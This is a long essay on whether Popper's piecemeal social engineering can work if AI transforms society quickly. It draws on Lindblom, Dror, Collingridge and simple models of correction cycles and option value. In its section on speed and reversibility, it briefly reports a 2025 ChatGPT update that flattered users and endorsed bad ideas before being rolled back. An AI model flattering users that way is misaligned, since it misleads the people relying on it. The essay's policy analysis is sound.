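# Whether piecemeal reform remains possible when AI changes society very rapidly

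## Piecemeal reform, the open society and rapid AI change

Piecemeal reform tries to improve a society by changing one institution at a time. A government alters a tax, a court or an insurance scheme, watches the results, and corrects its mistakes before going further. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the Austrian philosopher of science Karl Popper called this "piecemeal social engineering" and argued for it over comprehensive planning, which remakes a whole society to a single design.

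Piecemeal reform takes time. People have to notice that a policy is doing harm, agree on a remedy, enact it, and wait to see whether it works. If artificial intelligence (AI) compressed decades of social change into a few years, there might be no time for any of this. Whether piecemeal reform could survive such a period depends on what it requires, which is less obvious than its name suggests.

### The open society

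In an open society, people can criticise and change their laws, policies and rulers without violence. Popper contrasted it with the "closed" or tribal society, whose members submit to custom as if to magic, and wrote that the open society "sets free the critical powers of man". Wout Cornelissen (2014) connects this to politics in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, explaining that once people stop treating laws as taboos, they can argue about them and change them according to how the argument turns out.

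Popper's deliberately modest view of democracy follows from this. He asked how to design institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule, since any answer (the wise, the workers, the people) leaves the chosen rulers unchecked. He defined democracies as "governments of which we can get rid without bloodshed" and tyrannies as governments that only a successful revolution can remove.

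Voters do not need to be wise for this to work, but they do need to know whom to blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he preferred two-party systems to proportional representation because voters can assign a failure to the party in power, and defeat forces that party to learn from it. The entry also notes that he overlooked how often American government is divided between parties, which makes it unclear who is responsible even in a two-party system. In any case, voters can punish a government only for harms they know about by election day.

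Popper also thought that social upheaval turns people against openness. He used the term "strain of civilization" for the isolation and anxiety that many people feel in an open society, and he traced the reactionary movements of ancient Athens partly to the shock of rapid change. Cornelissen notes that Popper saw the same pattern in the spread of doctrines of historical destiny during the industrial revolution and after the American and French revolutions. So rapid change might threaten an open society even if its institutions kept up, because frightened people may stop wanting openness.

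### Piecemeal and utopian engineering

In chapter 9 of the book, Popper contrasts two kinds of social reform. The "utopian" engineer first draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and then works out the steps that lead to it. The piecemeal engineer has no such blueprint and looks for "the greatest and most urgent evils of society". *The Open Society as an Enemy* (J. McKenzie Alexander, 2024), a critique by a philosopher who largely shares Popper's values, quotes Popper's list of suitable piecemeal projects: health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgeting against depressions, and educational reform. Each of these projects also has a blueprint, but only for a single institution.

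Unemployment insurance is an example of piecemeal reform. A parliament sets a rate of benefit and a limit on how long people can claim it. Officials then count the claims, look at how quickly people find work, and hear from people the scheme has failed. Parliament can lengthen the limit if it proves too short, or abolish the scheme if the whole idea proves bad, leaving schools and courts much as they were. Popper observed that societies constantly run small experiments like this, whenever an insurer sells a new kind of policy or a government introduces a new tax. He compared the reformer to a mechanical engineer, who improves a machine through many small adjustments to existing models.

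Popper thought reformers should fight evils rather than pursue an ideal society, partly because he believed that suffering has a moral claim on others that the increase of happiness lacks. His practical reason was that people know misery from experience and can agree that it is bad, whereas they have no experience of a perfect society and will quarrel about what it contains. A society that only has to agree that something is hurting people can therefore act sooner than one that has to settle what the good life is.

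Deciding what counts as a failure is still harder than Popper made it look. On Cornelissen's reading, engineers find efficient means to ends that citizens choose. Cornelissen argues that this makes it hard to keep piecemeal and utopian engineering distinct, because Popper explains how people can test means rationally but has no comparable account of how they can choose ends rationally. Whether or not this criticism of Popper succeeds, correcting errors requires people both to find out what a policy did and to decide whether they object to the results. Better measurement speeds up the first task much more than the second.

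Popper also had trouble applying the two categories. When he wrote the book, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, though most readers today would consider Soviet planning the obvious example of the utopian kind. He later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism.

### Three objections to comprehensive planning

Popper's first objection is that planners do not know enough. He wrote that the "sociological knowledge necessary for large-scale engineering is simply non-existent", and that nobody could have it, because knowledge of facts comes from experience and nobody had enough experience of planning on that scale. Alexander points out that if the knowledge is missing only because nobody has tried hard enough to get it, someone could try and might succeed.

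He thinks the Soviet Union did try, and that its failure is better evidence for Popper's conclusion than the reason Popper gave. He takes his examples from a BBC documentary series. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in a district and only 800 people died, the workshops had to build the other 200 anyway. Planners measured a factory's success by how much raw material it used, so sofas got bigger and chandeliers became dangerously heavy, as Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1957.

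Popper also argued more generally that foresight is limited. The growth of knowledge affects the course of society, and nobody can predict what people will discover, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. Therefore nobody can predict the course of society. The argument seems to me strongest against detailed long-range plans and weaker against rough short-range ones. A burst of discovery driven by AI would make the future harder to foresee, so plans would go out of date sooner. But if planners' ignorance is only a practical matter, as Alexander's criticism allows, much more capable AI might reduce it.

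The second objection is that rebuilding a society concentrates power in a few hands. The work greatly inconveniences many people for a long time, and planners who mean to finish it must be able to override their complaints. If planners silence these critics, they also lose their best source of information about what is going wrong. Popper added that planners who find that people do not fit the plan will start trying to remould the people.

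Succession is also a problem, because rebuilding a society would take generations and the next leader may prefer a different blueprint and undo the earlier work. Alexander replies that every society has projects that benefit some people at the expense of others and needs skilled leaders to complete them, so he treats the lack of knowledge as the main objection. A transformation that took five years would spare the planners the problem of succession, but it would leave objectors even less time to be heard.

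The third objection, which matters most for what follows, is that changing many things at once makes it hard to tell what caused what. Popper thought that reform could yield reliable lessons only if it came close to an experiment in which a scientist changes the dose of a drug and holds other things steady. Suppose that a government reforms unemployment insurance, income tax and the schools in one year, and employment falls. The new tax may have caused the fall, or the insurance scheme may have, or the tax may have done damage that the insurance scheme partly hid. Nobody can tell which measure to reverse. The planners then have to improvise repairs without understanding the fault, which Popper mocked as "unplanned planning".

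Popper aimed this objection at utopian planners, but it also applies when no one has planned the changes. If new technology changes jobs, schools, courts and the news all at once, a government that makes a single modest reform will have the same trouble separating the reform's effects from those of everything else that is changing. Acting slowly and cautiously would not help. This is the most direct way rapid AI change could undermine piecemeal reform.

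Alexander accepts much of the case against utopian planning but concludes that Popper offers a false choice between fixing single problems and reconstructing everything. He argues that some problems are intertwined, so that solving one makes another better or worse, and that a sensible reformer would treat them together, which he calls multifaceted social engineering. He compares a reformer who makes only small improvements to someone who only ever takes small steps uphill and so stops on the nearest hilltop, though a much higher one may lie across the valley. If AI disrupted many institutions at once, more problems would presumably be intertwined in this way. Reformers would then have more reason to change several things together, just when it was hardest to learn from doing so.

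### Transformative AI, the intelligence explosion and the long reflection

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition specifies the size of the change but not how long it takes, and a transformation spread over eighty years would pose a very different problem for reformers than one that took eight.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems, and the gains may come faster with each round. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. An intelligence explosion is the usual reason people think transformative AI might arrive quickly, but forecasters disagree widely about how fast one would go and how soon it would affect society outside the laboratories.

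The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, deliberates before making irreversible choices about its future. The philosopher Toby Ord described it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second stage of a strategy in which humanity first reaches safety, then reflects, then acts on its conclusions. The idea appeals because of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. If a decision will bind everyone for thousands of years, a few extra decades of thought seem worthwhile.

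Critics who start from Popper find such a delay troubling. It works only if some authority can stop every state, company and individual that would rather act now, and that authority would have the kind of power Popper feared. Popper also thought practical knowledge came from trial and error, but people would be debating ways of living that nobody had tried. And they would be debating humanity's ultimate good, which he wanted public policy to leave largely alone. These critics think it is better to reform piecemeal, by keeping societies open to criticism, letting people try things, and repairing harms as they appear.

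Defenders of the long reflection can answer that they have no blueprint, and that postponing the choice of one is the opposite of imposing it. I think they are right that they need no design for the final society, but they do need one for the waiting period, and it would have to apply everywhere.

Piecemeal reform works only if societies can repair harms faster than new ones accumulate. The correction cycle is the time from the start of a harm until a remedy takes effect, including the time needed to detect the harm, decide on a remedy and enact it. Suppose, for illustration, that this cycle takes six years for a labour law. If jobs change substantially every thirty years, lawmakers get about five attempts before the problem has become a different one. If jobs change that much every three years, the law takes effect after the problem it was meant to solve has gone, and it may do harm of its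 own.

In the introduction to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper described contemporaries who argued that modern industry could not continue without collectivist planning, and that totalitarian forms of social life were therefore inevitable. He replied that no social science can support such sweeping prophecies. The claim that AI will make piecemeal reform impossible is also unproved and deserves similar suspicion, as does the claim that reform will manage somehow, as it always has.

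### What the method needs

The word "piecemeal" covers four conditions that don't always occur together: the surrounding society changes slowly, each step is small, people can undo a step, and they have time to observe its results before the next decision is due. Reversibility varies in how fully and how quickly people can undo a step, and in what they lose by doing so.

The size of a change, its reversibility, its pace and the speed of feedback can vary independently. A country that moves its clocks forward an hour takes a very large step, but it could reverse it overnight. Publishing the recipe for a dangerous pathogen is a small step for a laboratory and can never be undone. Leaded petrol spread over decades, which gave governments ample time to respond, yet they were slow to act on the harm it did to children. A shopkeeper who changes a price may know by the evening whether it was a mistake.

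Whether piecemeal reform remains possible depends on which of four conditions it needs (slow change, small steps, reversible steps and time to observe) and which of these rapid AI change would remove. Each condition calls for a different remedy. If reformers chiefly need time to observe, institutions that detect and respond to harm sooner might be enough. If they need the surrounding society to stay fairly stable, the case for slowing AI is stronger. If they can have neither, advocates of comprehensive planning will argue that it should replace piecemeal reform.

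This section first covers what Popper and later writers assumed, then simple models and forecasts of AI's speed, records of how long governments take to respond, fast reforms in the past, experiments, and the errors that AI developers had to correct in 2026. It then uses this evidence to judge two disputed conclusions: that fast transitions force comprehensive planning, and that the principles of an open society favour slowing AI.

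## What Popper and later incrementalists assumed about pace, size and time to learn

Popper gave his fullest account of piecemeal reform in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as journal articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. Most of it attacks historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict a society's future. In sections 20 to 24 he set out his alternative and explained what makes a reform piecemeal, without requiring it to be small.

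### How large a piecemeal reform can be

In section 21 Popper considers whether the piecemeal and holistic approaches really differ, since he has set no limit on the scope of a piecemeal reform. He counts constitutional reform as piecemeal, and he allows that a series of reforms with a common tendency, such as towards more equal incomes, might change a country's class structure. He draws no exact line between the two methods but describes two attitudes. The piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how far a reform will have to go, while the holist "has decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary" (quoted in Cornelissen). Popper thought that in practice the two differ mainly in caution and in how well they prepare for surprises.

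Popper limited the size of reforms indirectly. His piecemeal engineers avoid reforms so complicated that they cannot tell what caused what, and they proceed by "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved" (quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*). A country could replace its voting system within this limit, but probably not if it also changed its currency and land law in the same year. The limit therefore depends on how much a society can observe and explain. A government with good statistics and a free press can attempt a larger reform than one with neither.

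In section 24, Popper warns that it is very hard to learn from very big mistakes. One reason is the difficulty of tracing effects to causes, which the previous section described. The other is moral, because people find it hard to criticise a policy on which many lives depend. It is much easier for a minister to admit that closing one school was a mistake than to admit that reorganising every school harmed a generation of children. Other people also find the larger failure harder to raise with the minister.

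Popper thought, however, that large measures do not always silence critics. A democracy defending itself against an attack can take sweeping measures with public support and leave criticism free, whereas a government preparing an attack has to suppress criticism (Knowt, *Popper 1944*, study notes on the text). So a society can act on a large scale and stay open if most people already agree about the danger.

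### What Popper took for granted about time

Popper gave no figure for how quickly results have to arrive, and his examples suggest that he did not consider delay a separate problem. The social experiments he listed in section 24 include new taxes and insurance policies, a grocer opening a shop, someone who queues for the theatre and learns to book a seat next time, and policies against the trade cycle. The theatregoer learns the result the same evening and the grocer within a few months, while a government that tries to smooth out booms and slumps may wait most of a decade to see both, by which time a different government may be pursuing a different policy.

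Comparing a reform's expected and actual results is useful only if the actual results appear before the reformer has to decide again. Popper assumed they would, which was usually reasonable in the 1940s. Most of his examples concern institutions that would still be recognisable when the results came in.

He also assumed that reformers could adjust a measure that went wrong, which is a weaker requirement than being able to reverse it. Suppose a government lets employers use AI to screen job applicants, and three years later finds that the systems reject qualified older people. It may be unable to return to the old arrangement, because the recruiters have left and the number of applications has grown tenfold. It can still require audits or give rejected applicants a right of appeal. Popper's reformers need some useful step they can take next, and they need to know enough to choose it.

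Popper's claim that people can readily agree about evils is also an assumption about time, because slow agreement delays a remedy just as slow measurement does. The political scientists John Dryzek and Brian Ripley doubt this claim in *The Ambitions of Policy Design* (1988). Their counterexample is racial discrimination in the United States, an evil on which quick agreement should have been especially likely. When civil rights became a prominent issue in the 1960s, Americans did not even agree on what the problem was. Dryzek and Ripley argue that most policy debates are disputes about which problems are urgent. A government facing rapid AI change might have good figures on falling wages in some occupation and still spend years arguing over whether the fall was an injustice or ordinary progress.

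### Whether the line between piecemeal and utopian holds

Cornelissen argues that Popper's distinction looks like one of scale but is not. He cites Popper's statements in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that reformers should change institutions little by little "until we have more experience", and that the knowledge needed for large-scale engineering does not exist "at present". These qualifications imply that people might one day have enough experience to justify large-scale planning. If so, whether a programme is acceptable depends on the success of earlier experiments, not on its size. Popper retreats to a difference in "point of view", but Cornelissen thinks this does not help much, because a scientific attitude already presupposes that one values science and wants to apply it to politics.

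He is right that Popper has no principled limit on the scale of reform. But Popper could condemn the planners he had in mind without one, because they had fixed the size of the reconstruction before learning anything and would have to silence people who reported failures. Popper's remaining test is whether reformers can find out that they were wrong and act on it. A large reform whose effects are plain can pass this test, while a small one whose effects nobody measures can fail it.

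By this test, reformers could take larger steps and still be working piecemeal if AI systems made it much easier to trace the effects of policies. But if AI changed everything around a policy at the same time, they might learn nothing even from modest steps.

Dryzek and Ripley go further than Cornelissen and call the distinction between piecemeal and holistic reform irrelevant. They would keep only Popper's demand that everyone be free to criticise a policy and its effects. On their account, policies fail when officials suppress criticism, when hierarchies distort information, and when governments impose designs on reluctant communities. Hierarchy may be adequate for routine work, but it does badly in a complicated and changeable environment because subordinates shape their reports to make themselves look good. That is a good reason to protect critics during a fast transition, but openness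 alone does not give reformers enough time to learn, because critics cannot report effects that have not yet appeared.

### Lindblom's case for small steps

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar method without starting from the philosophy of science. In *The science of "muddling" through* (1959), he imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. Under the "root" method, which nobody can carry out, the official would rank every relevant value, including full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings. He would then list all possible policies, from abolishing prices to abolishing controls, and calculate which served those values best. Under the "branch" method, the official picks a simple goal such as keeping prices level, compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, chooses, and expects to do the same again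 soon.

Popper and Lindblom both wanted reform to proceed by trial and error, but Popper wanted small steps so that reformers could identify the cause of a result, while Lindblom wanted them so that officials could stay close to what they already knew. Lindblom's official predicts the effects of a small step from the record of similar steps, and so needs no general theory of a problem such as inflation. He must therefore assume that the past record remains a good guide, which Popper's reformer need not do.

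Lindblom argued that officials who take frequent small steps can remedy an error sooner than those who take big steps at long intervals. In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), he added that incremental change need not be slow, because its speed depends on how often the steps come as well as on their size. A government that raises a benefit by 2 per cent every quarter raises it by 37 per cent over four years, more than it would by making a single 25 per cent increase in that time.

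This is the best reply to the view that "piecemeal" means "slow", but it depends on results arriving as quickly as decisions are made. If a rise in benefits takes two years to affect how long people stay out of work, a government that adjusts benefits every quarter will make eight decisions before it learns anything from the first.

In *Incrementalism* (2015), a review of the debate, the political scientist Jonathan Bendor writes that Lindblom's approach no longer exists as a distinct school of policy-making. Its main components, which are searching among nearby options, adapting repeatedly, and drawing on many minds, flourish instead in computer science and operations research. A programmer can run thousands of trials on the same problem in an afternoon, while legislators get a handful in a career, and the problem changes between them.

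Lindblom also relied on organised interests to notice mistakes. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of his assumptions, reports his argument that every important value or interest has a "watchdog", and connects it to his belief that bargaining among such groups can represent a society's values better than any attempt at a complete analysis. Dairy farmers, for example, have a union that will object within days to a bad milk price. People whose work or savings are harmed in a new way have no association yet, and may not know that others have had the same experience. Watchdogs take time to form, and rapid change would produce new harms faster than groups could organise around them.

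### Dror's three conditions

The Israeli policy scholar Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964). He thought muddling through can be sensible, but only in a stable society. The results of present policies must be satisfactory enough that small improvements will do, and the problems and the means available for dealing with them must stay much the same from one decision to the next. Where these conditions fail, he thought, Lindblom's advice gives officials an excuse for inertia.

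Rapid AI change would not remove all three conditions equally. The condition that present policies be satisfactory would hold for some policies and fail for others, and the answer also depends on who is judging. Dror set a low bar, since he meant satisfactory to policy-makers and the groups on which they depend. Dryzek and Ripley recall Martin Luther King's criticism, in his letter from Birmingham jail, of white moderates who kept advising black Americans to be patient, and they suspect that people's taste for gradual reform depends on their place in society. AI adds the danger that a good policy becomes a bad one without being changed. Unemployment insurance that pays for six months suits workers who usually find a similar job within four. If those jobs disappeared, the same insurance would leave most claimants without support after six months, and a 5 per cent increase would not fix that.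 Road maintenance and the registration of births might work as well as ever.

The assumption that problems stay similar over time looks more vulnerable. Over many years, schools got better at catching pupils who copied published sources, using software that matched passages against a database. Once pupils could ask a language model for a new essay, there was no source to match, and the schools' experience of improving the old software was little help in deciding what to do. Officials in this position lack the record of similar past steps that Lindblom's method relies on, and can only extrapolate from a different problem.

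The effect on means is harder to judge, because a sudden change in the available means may be an improvement. AI that read every complaint sent to a ministry and found the common pattern in an hour would help the ministry detect harm sooner. Dror worried that officials would keep using familiar tools after better ones had appeared, and that they could not learn from experience with the old tools how the new ones behave. Both worries apply here, because a ministry that ignores the new system will still detect harm slowly, while one that adopts it will rely on it without knowing which harms it misses.

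Dror's objection therefore weakens Lindblom's incrementalism more than Popper's. An official who predicts from precedent has no basis for prediction when precedents stop applying. Popper's reformer expects to be surprised and can try something unprecedented, as long as the result is visible. Dror's conditions give a government reason to take bolder steps when circumstances change abruptly, and *The Poverty of Historicism* does not rule out bold steps that people can test.

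### Thresholds and delayed effects

In *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), the political theorist Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner argued that incrementalists need the theory they claim to do without, because without one they cannot know whether a small trial is informative. Small trials can be uninformative when a change has little effect until it passes a certain threshold, or when its effects appear only after a delay.

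Reformers who check results after each small step can miss harm that shows only once a threshold is passed. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock had collapsed. For years before that, trawlers had kept catching fish at healthy rates because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals, so each season's catch seemed to confirm that the last season's had been safe. Similarly, a firm might hand one task after another to AI without dismissing anyone, then abolish the post when too few tasks remained to fill a week. An official who checked employment after each step would see no effect until the last.

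Thresholds can also make a good remedy look useless when it is tried on a small scale. Dryzek and Ripley mention Paul Schulman's observation that projects like the American space programme need large commitments of resources to produce anything at all. The size of a step also does not show how much it will commit people to. Dryzek and Ripley add that a small step may commit a government to larger ones. For example, a short stretch of motorway may congest the roads leading to it, and the government then builds more motorway to relieve them.

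Delay produces a different error. Suppose officials relax a safety limit once a year and each relaxation takes four years to cause visible harm. By the time the first harm appears, they have relaxed the limit three more times. Even if they stop at once, harm from those three steps will keep appearing for another three years. Caution at each step does not help, because they judged every step by evidence about a much earlier situation. Dryzek and Ripley point out that reformers with a weak theory cannot know how long to wait before calling an experiment a success or a failure.

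This criticism bears more directly on AI than Dror's does. Faster research and faster software would shorten the interval between decisions, but some effects would still take as long to appear. If children learn to write with an AI tutor from the age of five, nobody can observe how they write at twenty-five for another twenty years. Test scores after one term might serve as an early sign, but judging whether they are a good one again requires a theory. So the speed of AI itself matters less than the gap between how quickly people make decisions and how long the slowest important effects take to appear.

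### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge made a similar argument about technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change or stop a new technology, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, the technology is so bound up with the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. His example was the car. In its early years, a British royal commission thought its worst effect was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the toll of accidents, pollution and traffic, they had built suburbs around the car.

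Collingridge doubted that anyone could foresee a technology's social effects well enough to solve the dilemma by forecasting, so he proposed keeping technologies easy to change. He argued that decision-makers should assume they may be wrong and prefer options whose errors show up early and cost little to correct. This turns Popper's attitude into a rule for choosing between designs. It also takes into account the time needed to notice and correct a mistake, which Popper left out.

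Two hospitals might buy the same AI system for reading scans. One dismisses its radiologists, and the other keeps enough of them to check a sample of the readings and take over if necessary. The first saves more money. If the system later turns out to miss a certain type of tumour, the second can return to its own doctors within days, while the first has to hire from a shrinking profession in which training takes more than a decade. By Collingridge's rule, the second hospital made the better decision even if the system never fails, because nobody knew in advance whether it would.

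The second hospital gave up a saving to follow the rule, and competition makes that hard to do. If the hospitals compete for the same contracts, the cautious one may lose them. Collingridge recognised that competition is one reason technologies become hard to change. The rule also gives little guidance on a step that nobody can correct, such as publishing dangerous software that anyone can copy, except to avoid or delay it.

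Rapid change would make the dilemma worse. When a technology spreads over forty years, there is usually a period in the middle when its harms are visible but people do not yet depend on it completely, and governments do most of their useful regulating then. If AI systems spread through an economy in three years, that period might last a few months or not occur. People could still apply Collingridge's remedy, but they would have to do so before they had evidence of harm, and accept the drawbacks of flexibility on the basis of a general argument.

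The table lists what each author required. "Stated" marks conditions the author set out, and "implied" marks conditions the argument needs but the author did not spell out.

| Author | Pace of surrounding change | Size of a step | Undoing a step | Time to see results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | Implied: slow enough that reformers can trace a result to its cause | Stated: no fixed limit, but simple enough to separate causes from effects | Implied: reformers can adjust a measure, though not always return to the old one | Implied: results appear before the next decision |
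| Lindblom | Implied: past steps still predict the effects of similar ones | Stated: small departures from present policy | Stated: officials can remedy errors fairly quickly | Implied: results arrive as often as decisions |
| Dror | Stated: problems and means stay much the same | Stated: small steps are enough only if present policies are broadly satisfactory | None given | None given |
| Goodin and Waldner | None given | Stated: large enough to have an effect, without crossing a harmful threshold | Stated: a step can leave no way back | Stated: delayed effects can mislead reformers who judge early |
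| Dryzek and Ripley | Stated: muddling through does badly in rapid social change | Stated: matters less than openness to criticism | Stated: a small step may commit a government to larger ones | Stated: reformers need a theory of how long to wait |
| Collingridge | Implied: knowledge of harm grows before people depend on the technology | Stated: mistakes should cost little | Stated: correction should be quick and cheap | Stated: errors should show up early |

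## Speed, scale and reversibility in simple models

Collingridge advised people to prefer choices they can easily correct, but he did not say how large the benefit is or how much of it rapid change would remove. Simple models can provide part of the answer if they treat speed, scale and reversibility as separate properties of a change. The time a society has to observe results then depends on how fast the change is relative to the society's response.

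### Three properties that vary separately

Speed is how quickly a change goes from its start to its full effect. Scale is how many people and institutions the change affects, and how deeply. Reversibility, as before, is how easily people can undo it.

Changes to software can be fast and still reversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Users complained, and the company restored the previous version within a week.

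An extinction can be slow and irreversible. Farming and hunting reduced the aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, over thousands of years. Polish kings protected the last herd, but the last animal died in 1627, and nobody has been able to bring the species back.

A tax can be very large and still reversible. Malaysia introduced a 6 per cent tax on most goods and services in 2015, and it soon raised about a fifth of federal revenue. The opposition promised to abolish it, won the election of May 2018, and cut the rate to zero within a month. Businesses did not, however, get back what they had spent on new accounting systems.

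People can often undo a step without undoing its effects. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. So it is more useful to ask how expensive it would be to get back to an acceptable state, and how long that would take.

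A technology can be harder to drop when people depend on it more deeply. *ChatGPT* reached 100 million users within two months of launching, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that "depth of integration tells a more complex story". A user can cancel a subscription in a minute, while a firm that has dismissed its translators and rewritten its contracts around machine translation may need years to go back. Early adoption figures therefore measure how fast the most easily reversed kind of use spreads.

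*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats "practically irreversible change" as the core of any transformative change, and treats the size of the change, or extremity, as a separate dimension. Its examples include nuclear weapons, whose invention permanently altered how great powers think about war. On this definition, nobody could reverse transformative AI as a whole, but people could still reverse many of the individual steps, such as a court's use of AI to draft judgments.

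The three properties also affect one another. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, wrote in a shareholder letter quoted by Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, that companies should make irreversible decisions slowly and reversible ones quickly. This advice is sound when a decision stays reversible long enough for people to judge it. But a decision may become harder to reverse while they are still collecting evidence, and rapid change gives them less time.

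### How many corrections fit before it is too late

A simple model, constructed for this report, shows how speed limits the number of attempts a society gets to correct a harm. Its numbers are not estimates. Suppose a harm doubles every D months, one correction cycle takes L months, and the harm becomes impossible to repair once it reaches M times its size at first detection.

After t months the harm is 2^(t/D) times its original size, so it reaches the point of no return after D × log2(M) months. Dividing by the length of a cycle gives the number of complete cycles available:

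N = D × log2(M) / L, rounded down.

With M = 1,000, the harm can double almost ten times before it is too late. The table gives results for three cases. Its last column shows the size of the harm when the first remedy takes effect, relative to its size at detection.

| Harm doubles every | Correction cycle lasts | Time to the point of no return | Complete cycles | Harm at the first remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
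| 4 months | 36 months | about 40 months | 1 | 512 times |
| 4 months | 3 months | about 40 months | 13 | 1.7 times |
| 24 months | 36 months | about 20 years | 6 | 2.8 times |

The number of cycles depends only on the ratio of D to L. Cutting the correction cycle from 36 months to 3 allows thirteen attempts, as does slowing the harm until it doubles every 48 months. In this model, faster institutions and slower AI are interchangeable, and the choice between them depends on how hard each is to achieve and what its drawbacks are. In *Radical Optionality*, their essay on regulating transformative AI, Winter and Bullock favour building government capacity in advance. They warn that if governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". A regulator that has already hired its experts and obtained its legal powers has a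 shorter L when the harm appears.

A greater tolerance for harm adds little time. If harm doubles every four months, raising the point of no return from 1,000 to 10,000 times the original harm would give a society only about thirteen more months. It would still have time for just one 36-month cycle. To fit in a second, the point of no return would have to exceed 260,000 times the original harm.

Piecemeal reform relies on several attempts because reformers expect to get some things wrong. Suppose that each attempt has a one-in-three chance of fixing the problem, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success is then 91 per cent after six attempts and more than 99 per cent after thirteen. Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra attempts. A society can therefore act more slowly than the harm develops if it still has time for several attempts, but it will probably fail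 if it has time for only one.

Some of the model's omissions make it too pessimistic. Few harms keep doubling at a constant rate, since most run out of people to affect. Many have no point of no return. A partly successful remedy may slow the harm enough to leave time for another. Crises also make governments act faster, so L may shrink as the harm grows. The AI systems that speed up a harm may also speed up its detection.

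Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It starts counting at detection, but each doubling before then uses up part of the margin. Harms that appear together compete for the same ministers and parliamentary time, so a legislature that handled three in turn would have about four attempts at each, when it might have had thirteen at one alone. The model also counts a cycle as complete when a remedy takes effect, even if nobody can yet tell what the remedy did. Nobody knows M in advance, so a government may believe that it has another attempt when it does not. A later section reports measured lengths of correction cycles, which can replace the illustrative values of L, but there is no comparable record for M.

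### The value of waiting

The cycle model starts after people have taken a harmful step, but they may also choose to delay the step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year showed that the prospect of learning more gives a reason to put off an irreversible decision, such as clearing a forest or damming a valley. A government that preserves a forest today can still clear it next year, when it may know whether the trees contain a valuable drug, but if it clears the forest today, it loses that choice.

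Economists call the gain from delay quasi-option value. According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, it arises only when people are uncertain about the outcome, cannot reverse the step, and will learn something by waiting. It appears even when people have no dislike of risk and simply choose the option with the best average result.

Suppose a government can approve a new technology that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −120. Waiting a year costs 10 and reveals which value is correct.

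Suppose a technology has a 0.6 chance of yielding a benefit of 100 and a 0.4 chance of causing a loss of 120, and the government can find out which by waiting, at a loss of 10. If the government cannot reverse its approval, approving now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12. If it waits, it approves only a good technology, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. Under a conventional cost-benefit test, the government would approve now because 12 is more than zero, but waiting is worth 38 more. The government should wait even if the loss from delay is almost five times as large.

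Now suppose that the government can withdraw a bad technology and limit its total loss to 20. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, which is slightly better than waiting. The technology is as likely to be bad as before, but the smaller loss makes it worthwhile to find out by trying it.

If the harm grows so fast that the total loss reaches 60 before the government can withdraw the technology, acting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36, and waiting is again the better choice. The two choices are equal when the total loss is 25. Suppose the loss would be 20 if the government withdrew the technology at once, and would double with every four months of delay. It would pass 25 in less than six weeks. If it doubled every two years, that would take nearly eight months. Faster growth in the harm can therefore make a reversible step worse than waiting, even if the law on withdrawing it stays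 the same.

Delay can also do irreversible damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where acting early may waste money that nobody can recover, while acting late allows warming that nobody can undo. Similarly, a government that delays a medical AI system may lose patients the system would have saved, and a government that delays regulation may let a harmful practice spread too far to remove. The argument for waiting favors delaying whichever step is harder to undo, so both supporters and opponents of early regulation can appeal to it.

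The laboratory study *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's result that people who expect better information later will take a less irreversible position now. The size of the effect in real decisions is less clear. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much weight to give benefits outside the country, mattered considerably more. Waiting has a large value in the gamble above because the possible loss is large and a single year removes all the uncertainty, whereas few real delays reveal that much.

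### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), extends this reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. In its model, the economy has many sectors, each using an old technology. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to cause a disaster, meaning large and lasting social damage in every sector that uses it. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, on the reasoning that a better language model also writes better disinformation. When a disaster strikes, only some sectors can return to the old technology. The paper's example of a sector that cannot is secondary education, where schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning.

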